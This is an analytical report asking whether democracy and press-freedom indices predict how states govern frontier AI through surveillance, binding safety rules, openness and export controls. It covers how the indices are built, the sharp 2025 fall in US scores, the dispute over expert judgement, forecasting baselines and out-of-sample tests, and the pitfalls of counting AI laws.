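# Do Democracy Scores Predict How States Govern Frontier AI?

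## The question and the four choices states face

Each year, the V-Dem Institute in Sweden and Freedom House in the United States rate countries on elections, civil liberties and related conditions, and Reporters Without Borders, based in Paris, rates them on press freedom. A *democracy score* is the number that one of their indices gives a country for a year. Governments, researchers and journalists often use these scores, or a simpler division of countries into democracies and autocracies, when they discuss how states will handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They assume that a country's political system predicts how its government will treat the technology.

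Since 2017 states have made many decisions that can test whether democracy scores predict AI policy. Most concern safety rules, openness, exports, or the use of AI for surveillance. If the scores do predict policy, someone who knew them in advance should have predicted these decisions better than someone who did not. No published study appears to compare all the main indices with all four kinds of decision, so the evidence covers one kind at a time.

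### Frontier AI and the states that host it

General-purpose AI systems can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translating and generating images (Australia's Department of Industry, *International AI safety report 2025*, 2025). *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model loses that status when better ones arrive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) names Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini as frontier models in mid-2026, all of them American.

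The United States and China host nearly all the developers. Using counts from the research group Epoch AI, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025 and American organisations 68, which leaves 17 for the rest of the world. Counting 164 models in one year is a broad reading of "most capable", but other measures give much the same picture. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and China has about 15 per cent, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* of November 2025 found that only seven countries had a model among the top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel.

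Other states buy, adapt, regulate or restrict what these few produce. Many want to do more. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries that aim at greater self-reliance in AI. About 40 per cent of the projects that produce a model train it from scratch, and all of those models lag far behind the frontier. Most of the others whose origins are public adapt a foreign model. A country can also use AI heavily without having a developer at home. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI at the end of 2025, against 28.3 per cent in the United States.

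Nearly every state can decide how its police use AI or what its companies must disclose, but only the United States and China have a large frontier industry to govern. The United States scores far above China on all the main democracy indices, but the two also differ in wealth, alliances, legal tradition and much else, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences affects how they govern frontier AI.

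### The four choices

*Surveillance deployment* is a government's use of AI to identify, track or monitor people. For example, police can use face-recognition software to check passers-by on street cameras against a list of wanted people. Such software is narrower and older than frontier AI, and a state can buy it abroad. GIGA (2025), a Hamburg research institute, mentions Chinese involvement in Zimbabwe's surveillance systems. General-purpose models make surveillance a more serious concern because they could sift through more messages and records than any staff of human analysts could read.

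Safety regulation covers the duties that a state places on people who build or use AI. A *binding safety rule* is a legal duty that a regulator or court can enforce, unlike a strategy, a voluntary code or a declaration. Since August 2025, for example, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to disclose information about them and, if a model poses a systemic risk, to assess and reduce that risk, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By contrast, the statement on inclusive AI that some 60 countries signed at a Paris summit in February 2025 imposes no legal duty on developers.

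The choice about *openness* is how far a state allows or encourages wide access to AI. The clearest example is its policy on *open weights*, which are a model's trained parameters, published by the developer so that others can download and run the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released open weights under the permissive MIT licence, and the Chinese government allowed it. Openness also covers how a state treats foreign AI services and what it publishes about its own use of AI.

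*Export controls* are legal limits on what foreigners may receive, whether chips, the machines that make chips, model weights or access to a running model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, and that the more widely used model came back internationally on 1 July. Few states can exert this kind of pressure, because it requires control of something scarce that comes from only a handful of places. Akimitsu notes that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need.

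The choices also constrain one another. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so a government that permits publication gives up most of its power to decide which foreigners use that model. The June 2026 order used export law for what looks like a safety purpose, since the discovery of a way around the models' guardrails reportedly prompted it.

### National AI policy since 2017

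Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and China, Finland and the United Arab Emirates followed within the year. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries and counted 49 published strategies by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 in preparation. Other counts are lower. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, counts more than 80 by mid-2025, and Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021), in the *2021 AI Index Report*, found just over 30 in December 2020. The intentions stated in these strategies are much alike. Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 71 support national AI research and 68 endorse ethical use, though they differ on human rights and public participation. Ethical language is so common that it does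 little to distinguish one kind of government from another.

In 2023 governments began adding institutions and binding law to the plans. The United States and the United Kingdom created the first AI safety institutes that November, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and the EU's AI Act followed in 2024. In 2025 China finalised mandatory labels for AI-generated content, and Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed a national AI law. The US federal government moved the other way. It rescinded earlier directives in January 2025 and tried in December to curb state AI laws, including California's new safety law for large developers. It has since tightened control over frontier models, through the order to Anthropic and a June 2026 executive order that set up a standing process for government review before release. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI,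 Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. Hendrix (2026) reports in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* that Secretary-General António Guterres warned the General Assembly that week of "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few companies and individuals. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that competition between Washington and Beijing leaves other countries with little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

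### The common expectation

The usual view is that democracies regulate AI to protect rights, while autocracies use it to watch and censor their people. GIGA, for example, contrasts the EU's rights-centred rules with the state-led model of China, Russia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which it describes as combining AI with military and surveillance capabilities.

AI companies rely on the same view when they argue about policy. "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment," Anthropic wrote in a May 2026 paper. Its standing policy is to support strict controls on chip exports because it believes governments that answer to their people face checks on how they use powerful technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued since 2024 that either the United States and its allies will build AI and spread its benefits or authoritarian governments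 will use it to expand their power, as The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* recounts. Both companies' arguments about who should lead depend on a forecast that elected governments will use AI with more restraint than unelected ones.

The expectation makes four testable predictions. Other things being equal, a state with a higher democracy score should deploy less AI surveillance, adopt more binding safety rules, be more open, and aim its export controls at autocracies rather than fellow democracies. The first two predictions follow directly from the slogan. The third is less certain, because a democratic government might permit open weights out of respect for free expression or restrict them for fear of what its rivals would do with them. The fourth concerns which countries export controls target, and gives no reason to think that democracies will impose fewer of them.

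Even people who share the expectation qualify it. The Decoder reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, regards a government's use of AI for mass surveillance and propaganda against its own population as entirely illegitimate. He also wants new legislation or even a constitutional amendment to guard against such dangers in the United States, which suggests he does not think elections are enough protection. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment research paper, agrees that AI lets authoritarian leaders repress people faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but adds that it also helps activists organise and expose corruption. The Intercept (2026) is more hostile. It points out that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owns part of Anthropic, and it regards talk of a race with China as a means of fighting regulation.

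The most serious difficulty is that GIGA's own survey divides the democracies on regulation. It lists the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel with China, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as governments that favour business and light regulation, and it puts Japan, South Korea, Germany and France in a more cautious group. GIGA drew these groups in 2025 from a general reading of policy, and its placing of China is open to dispute because China has mandatory labelling rules.

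### Why the forecast matters

Allies need to know whether their supply of AI will last. The June 2026 order at first made no exception for friendly countries, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. A European ministry that had relied on American democracy to guarantee access would have planned badly.

Governments that license chips face a similar problem with their customers, who might resell the hardware or use it for repression. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. It gave eighteen close allies preferential access, shut out countries under arms embargoes almost entirely, and capped the computing power that everyone else could import. Some allies were placed in the middle tier and objected. The tiers were in effect predictions of how each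 buyer would behave, and they depended heavily on closeness to Washington.

The third choice is which states to choose as treaty partners. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) observes that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate. To do so, they must judge which states will sign an agreement and keep to it. The two prominent refusals to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris AI summit came from the United States and the United Kingdom, both long-standing democracies. Two refusals do not disprove a general tendency, but they are a reason not to infer a single government's intentions from its regime type.

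### Describing a state and foretelling its next decision

A democracy score describes conditions in a country over a year. Even an accurate score can be of little use for predicting what the government will decide next. For example, a US rule issued in January 2025 placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations had taken effect, and in June 2026 imposed a new and stricter kind of control, on access to running models. An index gives the United States one score for 2025, which covers both the January rule and its reversal four months later, so the score cannot be used to distinguish the two decisions.

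A yearly score could miss these reversals and still be useful for predicting AI policy if, across many states and years, forecasts based on it were more accurate than forecasts based only on something simpler, such as each country's wealth. To predict a decision, the score must also come before it. If a score falls after a government has built a surveillance system, the drop may be a result of that decision, and it could not have helped anyone predict it.

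## What the democracy and press-freedom indices measure

Whether a score can forecast a government's decisions depends on what it measures and when it was published. AI policy researchers can choose among six main indices. V-Dem publishes two, the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) and the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI). The others are Freedom House's *Freedom in the World*, the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, the Polity scores, and the World Press Freedom Index. All six rely at least partly on people's judgement of conditions in a country.

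### How V-Dem turns expert ratings into a score

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) splits democracy into hundreds of small questions, such as how hard a government tries to censor the press or whether it obeys court rulings. Its staff look up factual answers, such as the share of adults who may vote. Country experts answer the questions that call for judgement, mostly on a scale of 0 to 4.

According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), the project seeks at least five experts for each question, country and year, and the latest round averaged 5.1. At least three of the five should be citizens or permanent residents of the country, unless that would put them at risk or no independent person is available. About 85 per cent of the experts are academics, and each works alone. V-Dem turns away people close to political parties or senior officials. It keeps its experts'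 names secret for their safety and because governments have reasons to try to influence the ratings.

V-Dem combines experts' answers using a statistical model rather than a simple average, because one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "not really". The model assumes that each country has a true position on a continuous scale, which nobody can observe directly. Each expert perceives this position with some error, then picks a category according to personal cut-off points. From the pattern of agreement and disagreement, the model estimates the country's position and each expert's cut-off points and reliability. It adjusts for experts who are consistently stricter than their colleagues, and gives less weight to those whose ratings bear little relation to their colleagues' ratings.

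This works well within a country, but most experts rate only one. If Norway's experts were strict and Chile's lenient, the difference between the panels could show up in the scores as a difference between the countries. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country, and about 12 per cent have done so. It also asks experts to rate short descriptions of invented cases, which need no local knowledge. Coppedge and colleagues concede that the extra country ratings alone do not fully solve the problem, so they add a statistical step that gives those ratings more weight.

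The model produces a best estimate and a 68 per cent interval, which has about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. V-Dem treats a difference between two scores as real when their intervals do not overlap.

The EDI combines five components, each between 0 and 1: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (X). The formula takes the midpoint between multiplying them and averaging them:

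EDI = ½ (O × C × A × S × X) + ½ (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

Unlike multiplying, averaging lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another. If a country scored 1 on everything except freedom of expression, where it scored 0, the average would be 0.75 and the product 0, so its EDI would be 0.375.

The LDI adds a liberal component (L), which is the mean of three sub-indices: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. Its formula again mixes adding and multiplying:

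LDI = ¼ E + ¼ L + ½ (E × L), where E = EDI^1.585

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect score on the liberal component gets an LDI of 0.5. Raising the EDI to this power lowers every value between 0 and 1, so liberal protections count for less where elections are poor.

V-Dem's (2026) indicators for freedom of expression include media censorship, harassment of journalists, self-censorship and academic freedom. The dataset also covers internet censorship, but the EDI and LDI do not include it, and neither index has an indicator for digital surveillance. The scores reflect AI surveillance only indirectly, for instance if it makes people afraid to speak.

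V-Dem publishes new scores each March for the previous calendar year. The 2026 release covers 179 countries. V-Dem recalculates all earlier years with each release, so a country's 2019 score in the current dataset may differ from the one a forecaster could have looked up in 2020.

### Regime types

Many studies and news reports use V-Dem's four *regime types* instead of the scores. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its chief executive. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not free and fair, or basic freedoms are too weak. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and an EDI above 0.5. A liberal democracy must also have a liberal component above 0.8 and high ratings for access to justice and for transparent, predictable laws.

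A country has to pass all of these tests, so its LDI alone does not determine its regime type. Canada's LDI for 2025 was 0.74 and Italy's was 0.64, yet *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes Italy as a liberal democracy and Canada as an electoral one. Using regime type instead of the LDI would reverse the two countries' order.

Nord and colleagues count 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies in 2025. Thirteen of the electoral democracies are close enough to the boundary that they might be autocracies, and eight of the electoral autocracies might be democracies, so the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. V-Dem's Steering Committee endorses the main indices but not this classification. Freedom House also uses the label "electoral democracy", but with different thresholds, so two studies that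 use the term may cover different countries.

### Freedom in the World, the EIU index and Polity

Freedom House has rated countries since 1972. Analysts give each country 0 to 4 points on 25 questions, ten about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties, for a maximum of 100. The labels Free, Partly Free and Not Free give the two groups equal weight, so each political rights question counts for more in the label than in the total. According to Freedom House's *FAQ*, 134 analysts and 28 expert advisers worked on the latest edition. Each analyst proposes scores and defends them at a regional meeting, and staff make the final decision after seeking consensus. Analysts must tie any change in score to events of the year. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), published in March, covers 195 countries and 13 territories for 2025.

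Two of Freedom House's scoring rules matter for AI policy. It scores the conditions that people experience inside a country, whoever causes them, so foreign powers and armed groups can lower a score that many readers take as a judgment of the government. It also ignores what a government does abroad, so a state would lose no points for selling surveillance systems to dictators.

The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) has published its Democracy Index since 2006, usually releasing each edition early in the year after the one it covers. Its analysts answer 60 questions about 167 countries and territories, partly with the help of opinion surveys. The questions fall into five groups: elections, the working of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. The overall score, from 0 to 10, is the average of the five group scores, and a country needs about 8 to count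 as a full democracy. Because the index includes participation and culture, a country can lose points when its citizens stop voting or lose faith in democracy, even if the government has changed nothing.

Polity, produced by the Center for Systemic Peace in the United States, runs from −10 to +10. It rates how a country selects its chief executive, what limits the executive faces and how open political competition is, but not civil liberties as such. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* reports that Polity has lacked steady funding in recent years and no longer issues annual updates. This makes Polity a poor choice for studying AI policy, most of which is recent.

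### The World Press Freedom Index

Reporters Without Borders scores press freedom in 180 countries from 0 to 100. It combines a count of abuses against journalists and media outlets with a questionnaire that journalists, researchers and human rights defenders fill in. The score has five equally weighted components: political context, legal framework, economic context, sociocultural context and the safety of journalists. The economic component includes pressure from owners and advertisers, so a low score does not always indicate state censorship.

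The organisation introduced these five components in 2022. Before that it used different criteria and a scale on which lower numbers were better, and it warned against comparing scores from before and after the change. A study of AI policy since 2017 would therefore have to start in 2022 or treat the two periods separately. Otherwise the change in method could look like a change in press freedom.

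Each edition mainly describes the previous calendar year, so the 2025 edition is largely about 2024. V-Dem's 2025 score, published ten months later, is about 2025. A researcher who matched the two by their labels would be comparing different years.

### How closely the indices agree

Coppedge and colleagues compared the EDI with two older measures, using all the countries and years for which they had data. Its correlation was 0.85 with Polity and 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights rating. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the EDI has in common with each measure, about 72 per cent for Polity and 81 per cent for the Freedom House rating.

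These correlations are high, but most of the agreement probably comes from large and lasting differences, such as the gap between Norway and North Korea. Two indices can agree about that gap and still disagree about whether Norway is better governed than it was last year. Coppedge and colleagues also treat the correlations as limited evidence for V-Dem's accuracy, because they doubt the older indices and because few of those indices measure quite the same thing. For example, Polity rates the United States as nearly flawless over long periods when intimidation and limits on suffrage kept many citizens from voting, while the EDI shows American democracy developing gradually.

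The indices sort most countries in roughly the same way, so a forecaster's choice of index should make little difference when asking whether democracies in general regulate AI differently from autocracies. The choice may matter a great deal when asking whether a country changed its AI policy after becoming less democratic.

### The United States from 2024 to 2025

The democracy indices' largest recent disagreement over a change in score is about the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry. All the indices that still publish yearly scores recorded a fall there in 2025, but they differ greatly on its size.

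| Index | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% |
| Electoral Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Freedom in the World | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | 3% |
| EIU Democracy Index | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% |

The 68 per cent intervals for the United States in 2025 are 0.51 to 0.62 on the LDI and 0.69 to 0.79 on the EDI, and both 2024 estimates lie above these ranges. V-Dem calculates that only 36 of the 25,464 yearly LDI scores since 1789 followed a larger one-year fall than the 2025 US score did. The United States dropped to 51st of 179 countries, and Nord and colleagues moved it from liberal to electoral democracy, noting that it might still belong in the higher class.

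The United States lost three points in Freedom House's index in 2025, falling from 84 to 81 out of 100. Political rights went from 34 to 32 out of 40 and civil liberties from 50 to 49 out of 60. The score had also fallen by three points in 2017 and again in 2020, according to the series compiled by Pew Research Center, but Freedom House found no larger fall in 2025 among the 88 countries it rates Free. The new total put the United States level with South Africa and below South Korea and Panama, according to The Standard's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index*. Although small on a ten-point scale, the EIU's drop of 0.20 was the largest yearly fall since that index began.

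The US press-freedom score from Reporters Without Borders fell only slightly, from 66.59 (55th place) in the 2024 edition to 65.49 (57th) in the 2025 edition. Those editions mainly describe 2023 and 2024, so they contain little information about the year in which the other scores fell.

The fall came from declines in several V-Dem measures. Legislative constraints on the executive dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, and judicial constraints from 0.90 to 0.84. Between 2023 and 2025, the score for equality before the law and individual liberty fell from 0.94 to 0.82, and the score for freedom of expression from 0.94 to 0.73. Experts rated Congress's investigations of the executive at 3.7 out of 4 in 2023 and 2.3 in 2025.

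The LDI formula can be used to estimate how much each part contributed to the fall. The three liberal sub-indices average 0.76 for 2025, and the published scores imply an average of about 0.89 for 2024. The LDI would have ended near 0.67 if only this liberal component had fallen and near 0.65 if only the EDI had fallen, so the two contributed about equally. Since the fall in the EDI came mostly from freedom of expression, that component lowered the LDI almost as much as the weakened checks and legal protections combined.

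Elections contributed almost nothing, because V-Dem rescores them only in election years. The 2025 figures still use the ratings for the 2024 vote, and V-Dem notes that this limits how far the EDI could fall. The scores due in spring 2027 will include the November 2026 midterms, and that alone may move them sharply in either direction.

Freedom House blamed the decline on much the same things as V-Dem, including "both legislative dysfunction and executive dominance". Its score fell less largely because of its method. None of the seven topics it scores deals mainly with the legislature's oversight of the executive, which makes up a third of the liberal component in V-Dem's index. Freedom House also adds its points up, so a loss on one question does not reduce the value of the others, whereas V-Dem multiplies some terms, so losses in several areas compound. Finally, Freedom House's analysts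 score in whole points, so a country can get somewhat worse on a question without its score changing.

The indices had already diverged on the United States before 2025. Between 2020 and 2023, the country's LDI recovered from 0.73 to 0.79, while its Freedom in the World score stayed at 83. In 2024, the LDI fell to 0.75 and the Freedom in the World score rose by one point. A study of whether American AI policy shifts when democracy declines would first have to choose an index, because that choice determines which years count as declines.

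### The dispute over expert judgement

Some political scientists think experts' ratings have become too gloomy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng collected indicators that need little judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections and by how much. They found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade, although the expert-based indices showed one. They considered whether leaders had turned to subtler methods that simple counts miss, or whether experts had absorbed a pessimistic mood and begun to score more harshly. Their simulations showed that a change in experts' standards could by itself produce a decline like the published one. They could not rule out a real decline that only judgement can detect, but argued that the existing evidence did not establish it.

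Carl Henrik Knutsen and other scholars who work on V-Dem replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that every measure involves a trade-off between guarding against bias and covering the whole concept, and that supposedly objective counts leave out a great deal. For example, an election result does not show whether the government has frightened newspapers into silence. Deciding which facts to count, and what they mean, also takes judgement. Nord and colleagues cite President Trump's 225 executive orders in 2025, against 49 laws from Congress, as evidence of a concentration of power. Anyone can check both numbers, but it takes interpretation to decide whether they show an overreaching president or an unproductive legislature.

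V-Dem has tested its experts for bias, and every expert answers a questionnaire about age, sex, education, employment and views of democracy. Coppedge and colleagues report that only country of origin was consistently related to the ratings, and that domestic experts rated more harshly than foreign ones. V-Dem's model already uses the country an expert rates to estimate how strict that expert is.

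These tests do not fully answer Little and Meng's objection. The model estimates how strict each expert is by comparing experts with one another. If nearly all of them became stricter at the same time, their disagreements would look the same, and the scores could show a decline that had not happened. The invented cases offer some protection, since experts who had become stricter should rate the same cases more harshly than before. But experts need not rate these cases, and those who do usually see only a sample.

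In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Daniel Weitzel and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the published indices from easily observable facts alone, then used its predictions in place of the expert scores. Two of the colleagues, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, work on V-Dem. The predictions showed a decline that began later and was milder than in some of the indices. Freedom House's recent scores matched the observable facts least well. Experts' pessimism may therefore explain part of the published decline, but probably not all of it.

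If expert pessimism lowered every country's score by the same amount, it would do little harm to a study that compares countries' AI policies in a single year, because the countries' order would not change. It would do much more harm to a study that follows countries over time, because the supposed decline in democracy would coincide with the spread of AI laws and surveillance, and the two would seem connected. Even a single-year comparison is unreliable if experts are harsher on some countries than on others, perhaps because those countries are constantly in the news.

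Random error has a more predictable effect. It makes a score look like a weaker predictor than it is. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability, which is the share of the score's variation that is not noise. With a reliability of 0.8, for example, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.45. V-Dem publishes the full range of estimates behind each score, so researchers can check whether a result holds across that range. Freedom House and the EIU publish scores without uncertainty intervals.

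A score may also fall because of the surveillance it is supposed to predict. Freedom House, for example, asks whether people can speak freely in private, and an analyst who knows that a government has installed a large surveillance system may lower the rating for that reason.

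## What counts as predicting AI policy

Even a democracy score with no measurement error could fail to predict AI policy. People say that democracy "predicts" a policy based on several different kinds of findings, some of which would not help a forecaster.

### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose that states with higher democracy scores more often have a binding safety rule. This is a *correlation* among the states in the data. It could arise solely because democracies tend to be richer and can therefore afford more regulators.

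A stronger claim is that the relationship still holds after adding *controls*. The researcher puts the democracy score into a statistical model with other variables, such as income and population, and estimates how the chance of a rule changes with the score when those variables stay the same. Researchers call the estimate statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero, usually less than 5 per cent of the time. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of controls. If the model omits a relevant variable, such as EU membership, the estimate for democracy will include part of that variable's effect. Controlling for something that democracy itself brings about, such as independent regulators, removes part of democracy's effect from the estimate.

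A claim about *time order* adds that the score came before the policy. This can be hard to judge, because laws take years to make. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the European Parliament passed it in 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. A researcher could reasonably use the scores from any of those years. For most countries the choice matters little, because their scores change slowly.

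A forecaster needs a score that *improves guesses about cases not yet seen*. A score can pass the other tests and fail this one because the relationship is real but weak, or because it holds only for the countries and years in the data. A score can also forecast well without causing anything, as a barometer forecasts rain. That is enough for an ally wondering whether Washington will cut off its access to AI models, but someone who hopes that promoting democracy abroad will lead to better AI laws needs evidence that democracy causes them.

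### Baselines and out-of-sample tests

A *baseline* is a simple guess that a predictor must beat. If 30 of 100 states have a binding safety rule, guessing "no rule" for every state is right 70 times, so a democracy score that gets 70 states right does no better. Income is a tougher baseline, and so is guessing that each state will keep its current policy next year. That last guess is hard to beat because few states adopt or repeal a major AI law in any one year.

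Forecasters often state probabilities, which can be graded with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A perfect forecaster scores 0. In the example, giving every state a 30 per cent chance gives a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If forecasts that use the democracy score have a Brier score of 0.19, their error is about a tenth lower than this baseline.

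An *out-of-sample test* checks predictions on countries or years that the researcher did not use to form them. Without one, a model can look more accurate than it is because it has fit chance patterns in its data, which is called overfitting. Overfitting gets worse as the researcher tries more variables on a small set of countries.

A researcher can test a model on later years, for example by fitting it to 2017–2022 and predicting 2023–2025, or on countries left out when fitting it. Only the test on later years resembles real forecasting. Predicting AI policy this way is also hard, because chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022 and gave governments new reasons to act.

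### What conflict researchers found

Statistically significant variables can still predict poorly, as research on civil war has shown. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, compared each variable's significance with its predictive power in two of the most influential statistical models of civil war. They concluded that the usual focus on significance could badly mislead. The field had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance about where wars would start, beyond broad statements about income per person and population.

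Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, then tested a famous civil war model on later years. The model, published by James Fearon and David Laitin in 2003, uses eleven variables, including the Polity democracy score. Ward and his colleagues took each country's estimated risk of civil war in 1999, the last year of the original data, and projected it over the next ten years. Civil wars began in 40 of the resulting 1,310 cases, each of which covers one country in one year.

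The results depended on how high a risk counted as a warning. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the model predicted 2 of the 40 wars and raised no false alarms. At 10 per cent it predicted 15 and raised 245 false alarms, and at 5 per cent it predicted 24 and raised 495. Predicting peace in every case would have been right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the model at the 10 per cent threshold. The model's Brier score was 0.03, and giving every case the same 3 per cent risk would have scored about the same.

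Given one case in which a war began and one in which none did, Fearon and Laitin's model assigned the higher risk to the right one about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test was severe, because it held each country's circumstances at their 1999 values and the model was built to explain wars, not to forecast them. In the same paper, a newer model that Ward and colleagues built for forecasting, using monthly data, did about as well on new months as on old ones. So political events can be forecast, but a list of statistically significant variables may be a poor way to do it.

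In conflict research, Jack Goldstone and colleagues (2010) found that a new measure of regime type was the most powerful predictor of when political instability would begin, ahead of economic conditions, demography and geography. They credited this to specifying political institutions properly. A democracy score might likewise fail to forecast AI policy while a different measure of the same political system succeeds.

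An accurate average effect can still be misleading about a single government. Radean and Beger (2025), in *Not so average after all*, warn against "policy by average effect" because an average is a poor guide to individual cases when they vary widely. If democracy made a binding rule 20 percentage points more likely on average, the effect could be 40 points in half the states and zero in the other half, which would make the average wrong for every state.

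### How policy becomes data

Before running any of these tests, a researcher has to turn policy into numbers by deciding which event counts (a proposal, a vote, the date duties begin, or the first fine), whose acts count, and whether a missing record means the government did nothing. Each choice can make one kind of government look more active than another.

Measures of AI policy depend on whose acts they count. A count of laws passed by national parliaments misses China's main AI rules, which come from a government agency, the Cyberspace Administration. It also misses much of what the United States does. For 2024, Stanford HAI found 59 AI-related regulations from federal agencies and 131 AI-related laws from the states, compared with four from Congress.

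Some legislatures also publish fuller records than others. For another measure, Stanford HAI searched the minutes of 75 legislatures for mentions of AI, but China's National People's Congress does not publish full proceedings, so the researchers could search only the premier's yearly report. A secretive legislature will seem less interested in AI than an open one, so democracies may score higher partly because they publish more.

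A law may also have little effect. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, which announced the second edition of an index of 135 countries, found that laws and strategies were spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools needed to protect human rights. A test that treats every law as a working rule would overstate how much governments differ in practice.

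### Why counting laws misleads

The best-known law counts come from the AI Index, Stanford HAI's yearly report. The 2025 edition searched legislative websites in 116 countries and territories for laws whose full text contains "artificial intelligence". It found 204 laws from 2016 to 2024. The United States led with 27, followed by Portugal, a democracy, and Russia, an autocracy, with 20 each. Belgium had 18, and China, Germany and Japan had 4 each.

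The laws counted have little in common, but each adds one to its country's total, as a law with heavy fines for unsafe models would. One Russian act sets up a system for sharing anonymised personal data to support AI in government and restricts foreign access to sensitive datasets. A Latvian law requires campaigners to disclose AI-generated content in paid political advertising. A French law on access to cultural works counts because it lets a media regulator use AI to detect piracy. Belgium's example is a royal decree that creates an advisory committee. The government issues royal decrees, although the stated method covers only laws passed by legislatures.

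The count also leaves out repealed laws, so a government that regulated AI and then reversed its decision looks as if it had never acted. It excludes EU legislation too, so the AI Act, probably the most demanding AI law in the world, adds nothing to any member state's total.

For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI switched to data from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation, and covered only the G20 countries. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), the new method combines automated searches for several terms, including "machine learning", with AI-based analysis of legal texts and manual checks. Nine countries have totals in both editions.

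| Country | Laws 2016–24, 2025 edition | Laws 2016–25, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |

Russia's count of AI laws fell by three-quarters between the 2025 and 2026 editions, even though the newer data cover an extra year. The seven democracies average 11 laws and the two autocracies 12 in the 2025 edition, compared with 11.7 and 3 in the 2026 edition. Depending on the edition used, a researcher could conclude either that democracy is unrelated to AI legislation or that democracies pass about four times as many AI laws as autocracies. The newer method may be better at excluding laws that mention AI only in passing, but Stanford HAI still warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow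 ones.

### Classifying rules instead of counting them

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) classifies AI regulation on eleven metrics. It covers only binding rules, because voluntary guidelines that pass for regulation can give the public a false sense of safety. It therefore excludes the United Kingdom's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", which imposes no legal requirements despite its name.

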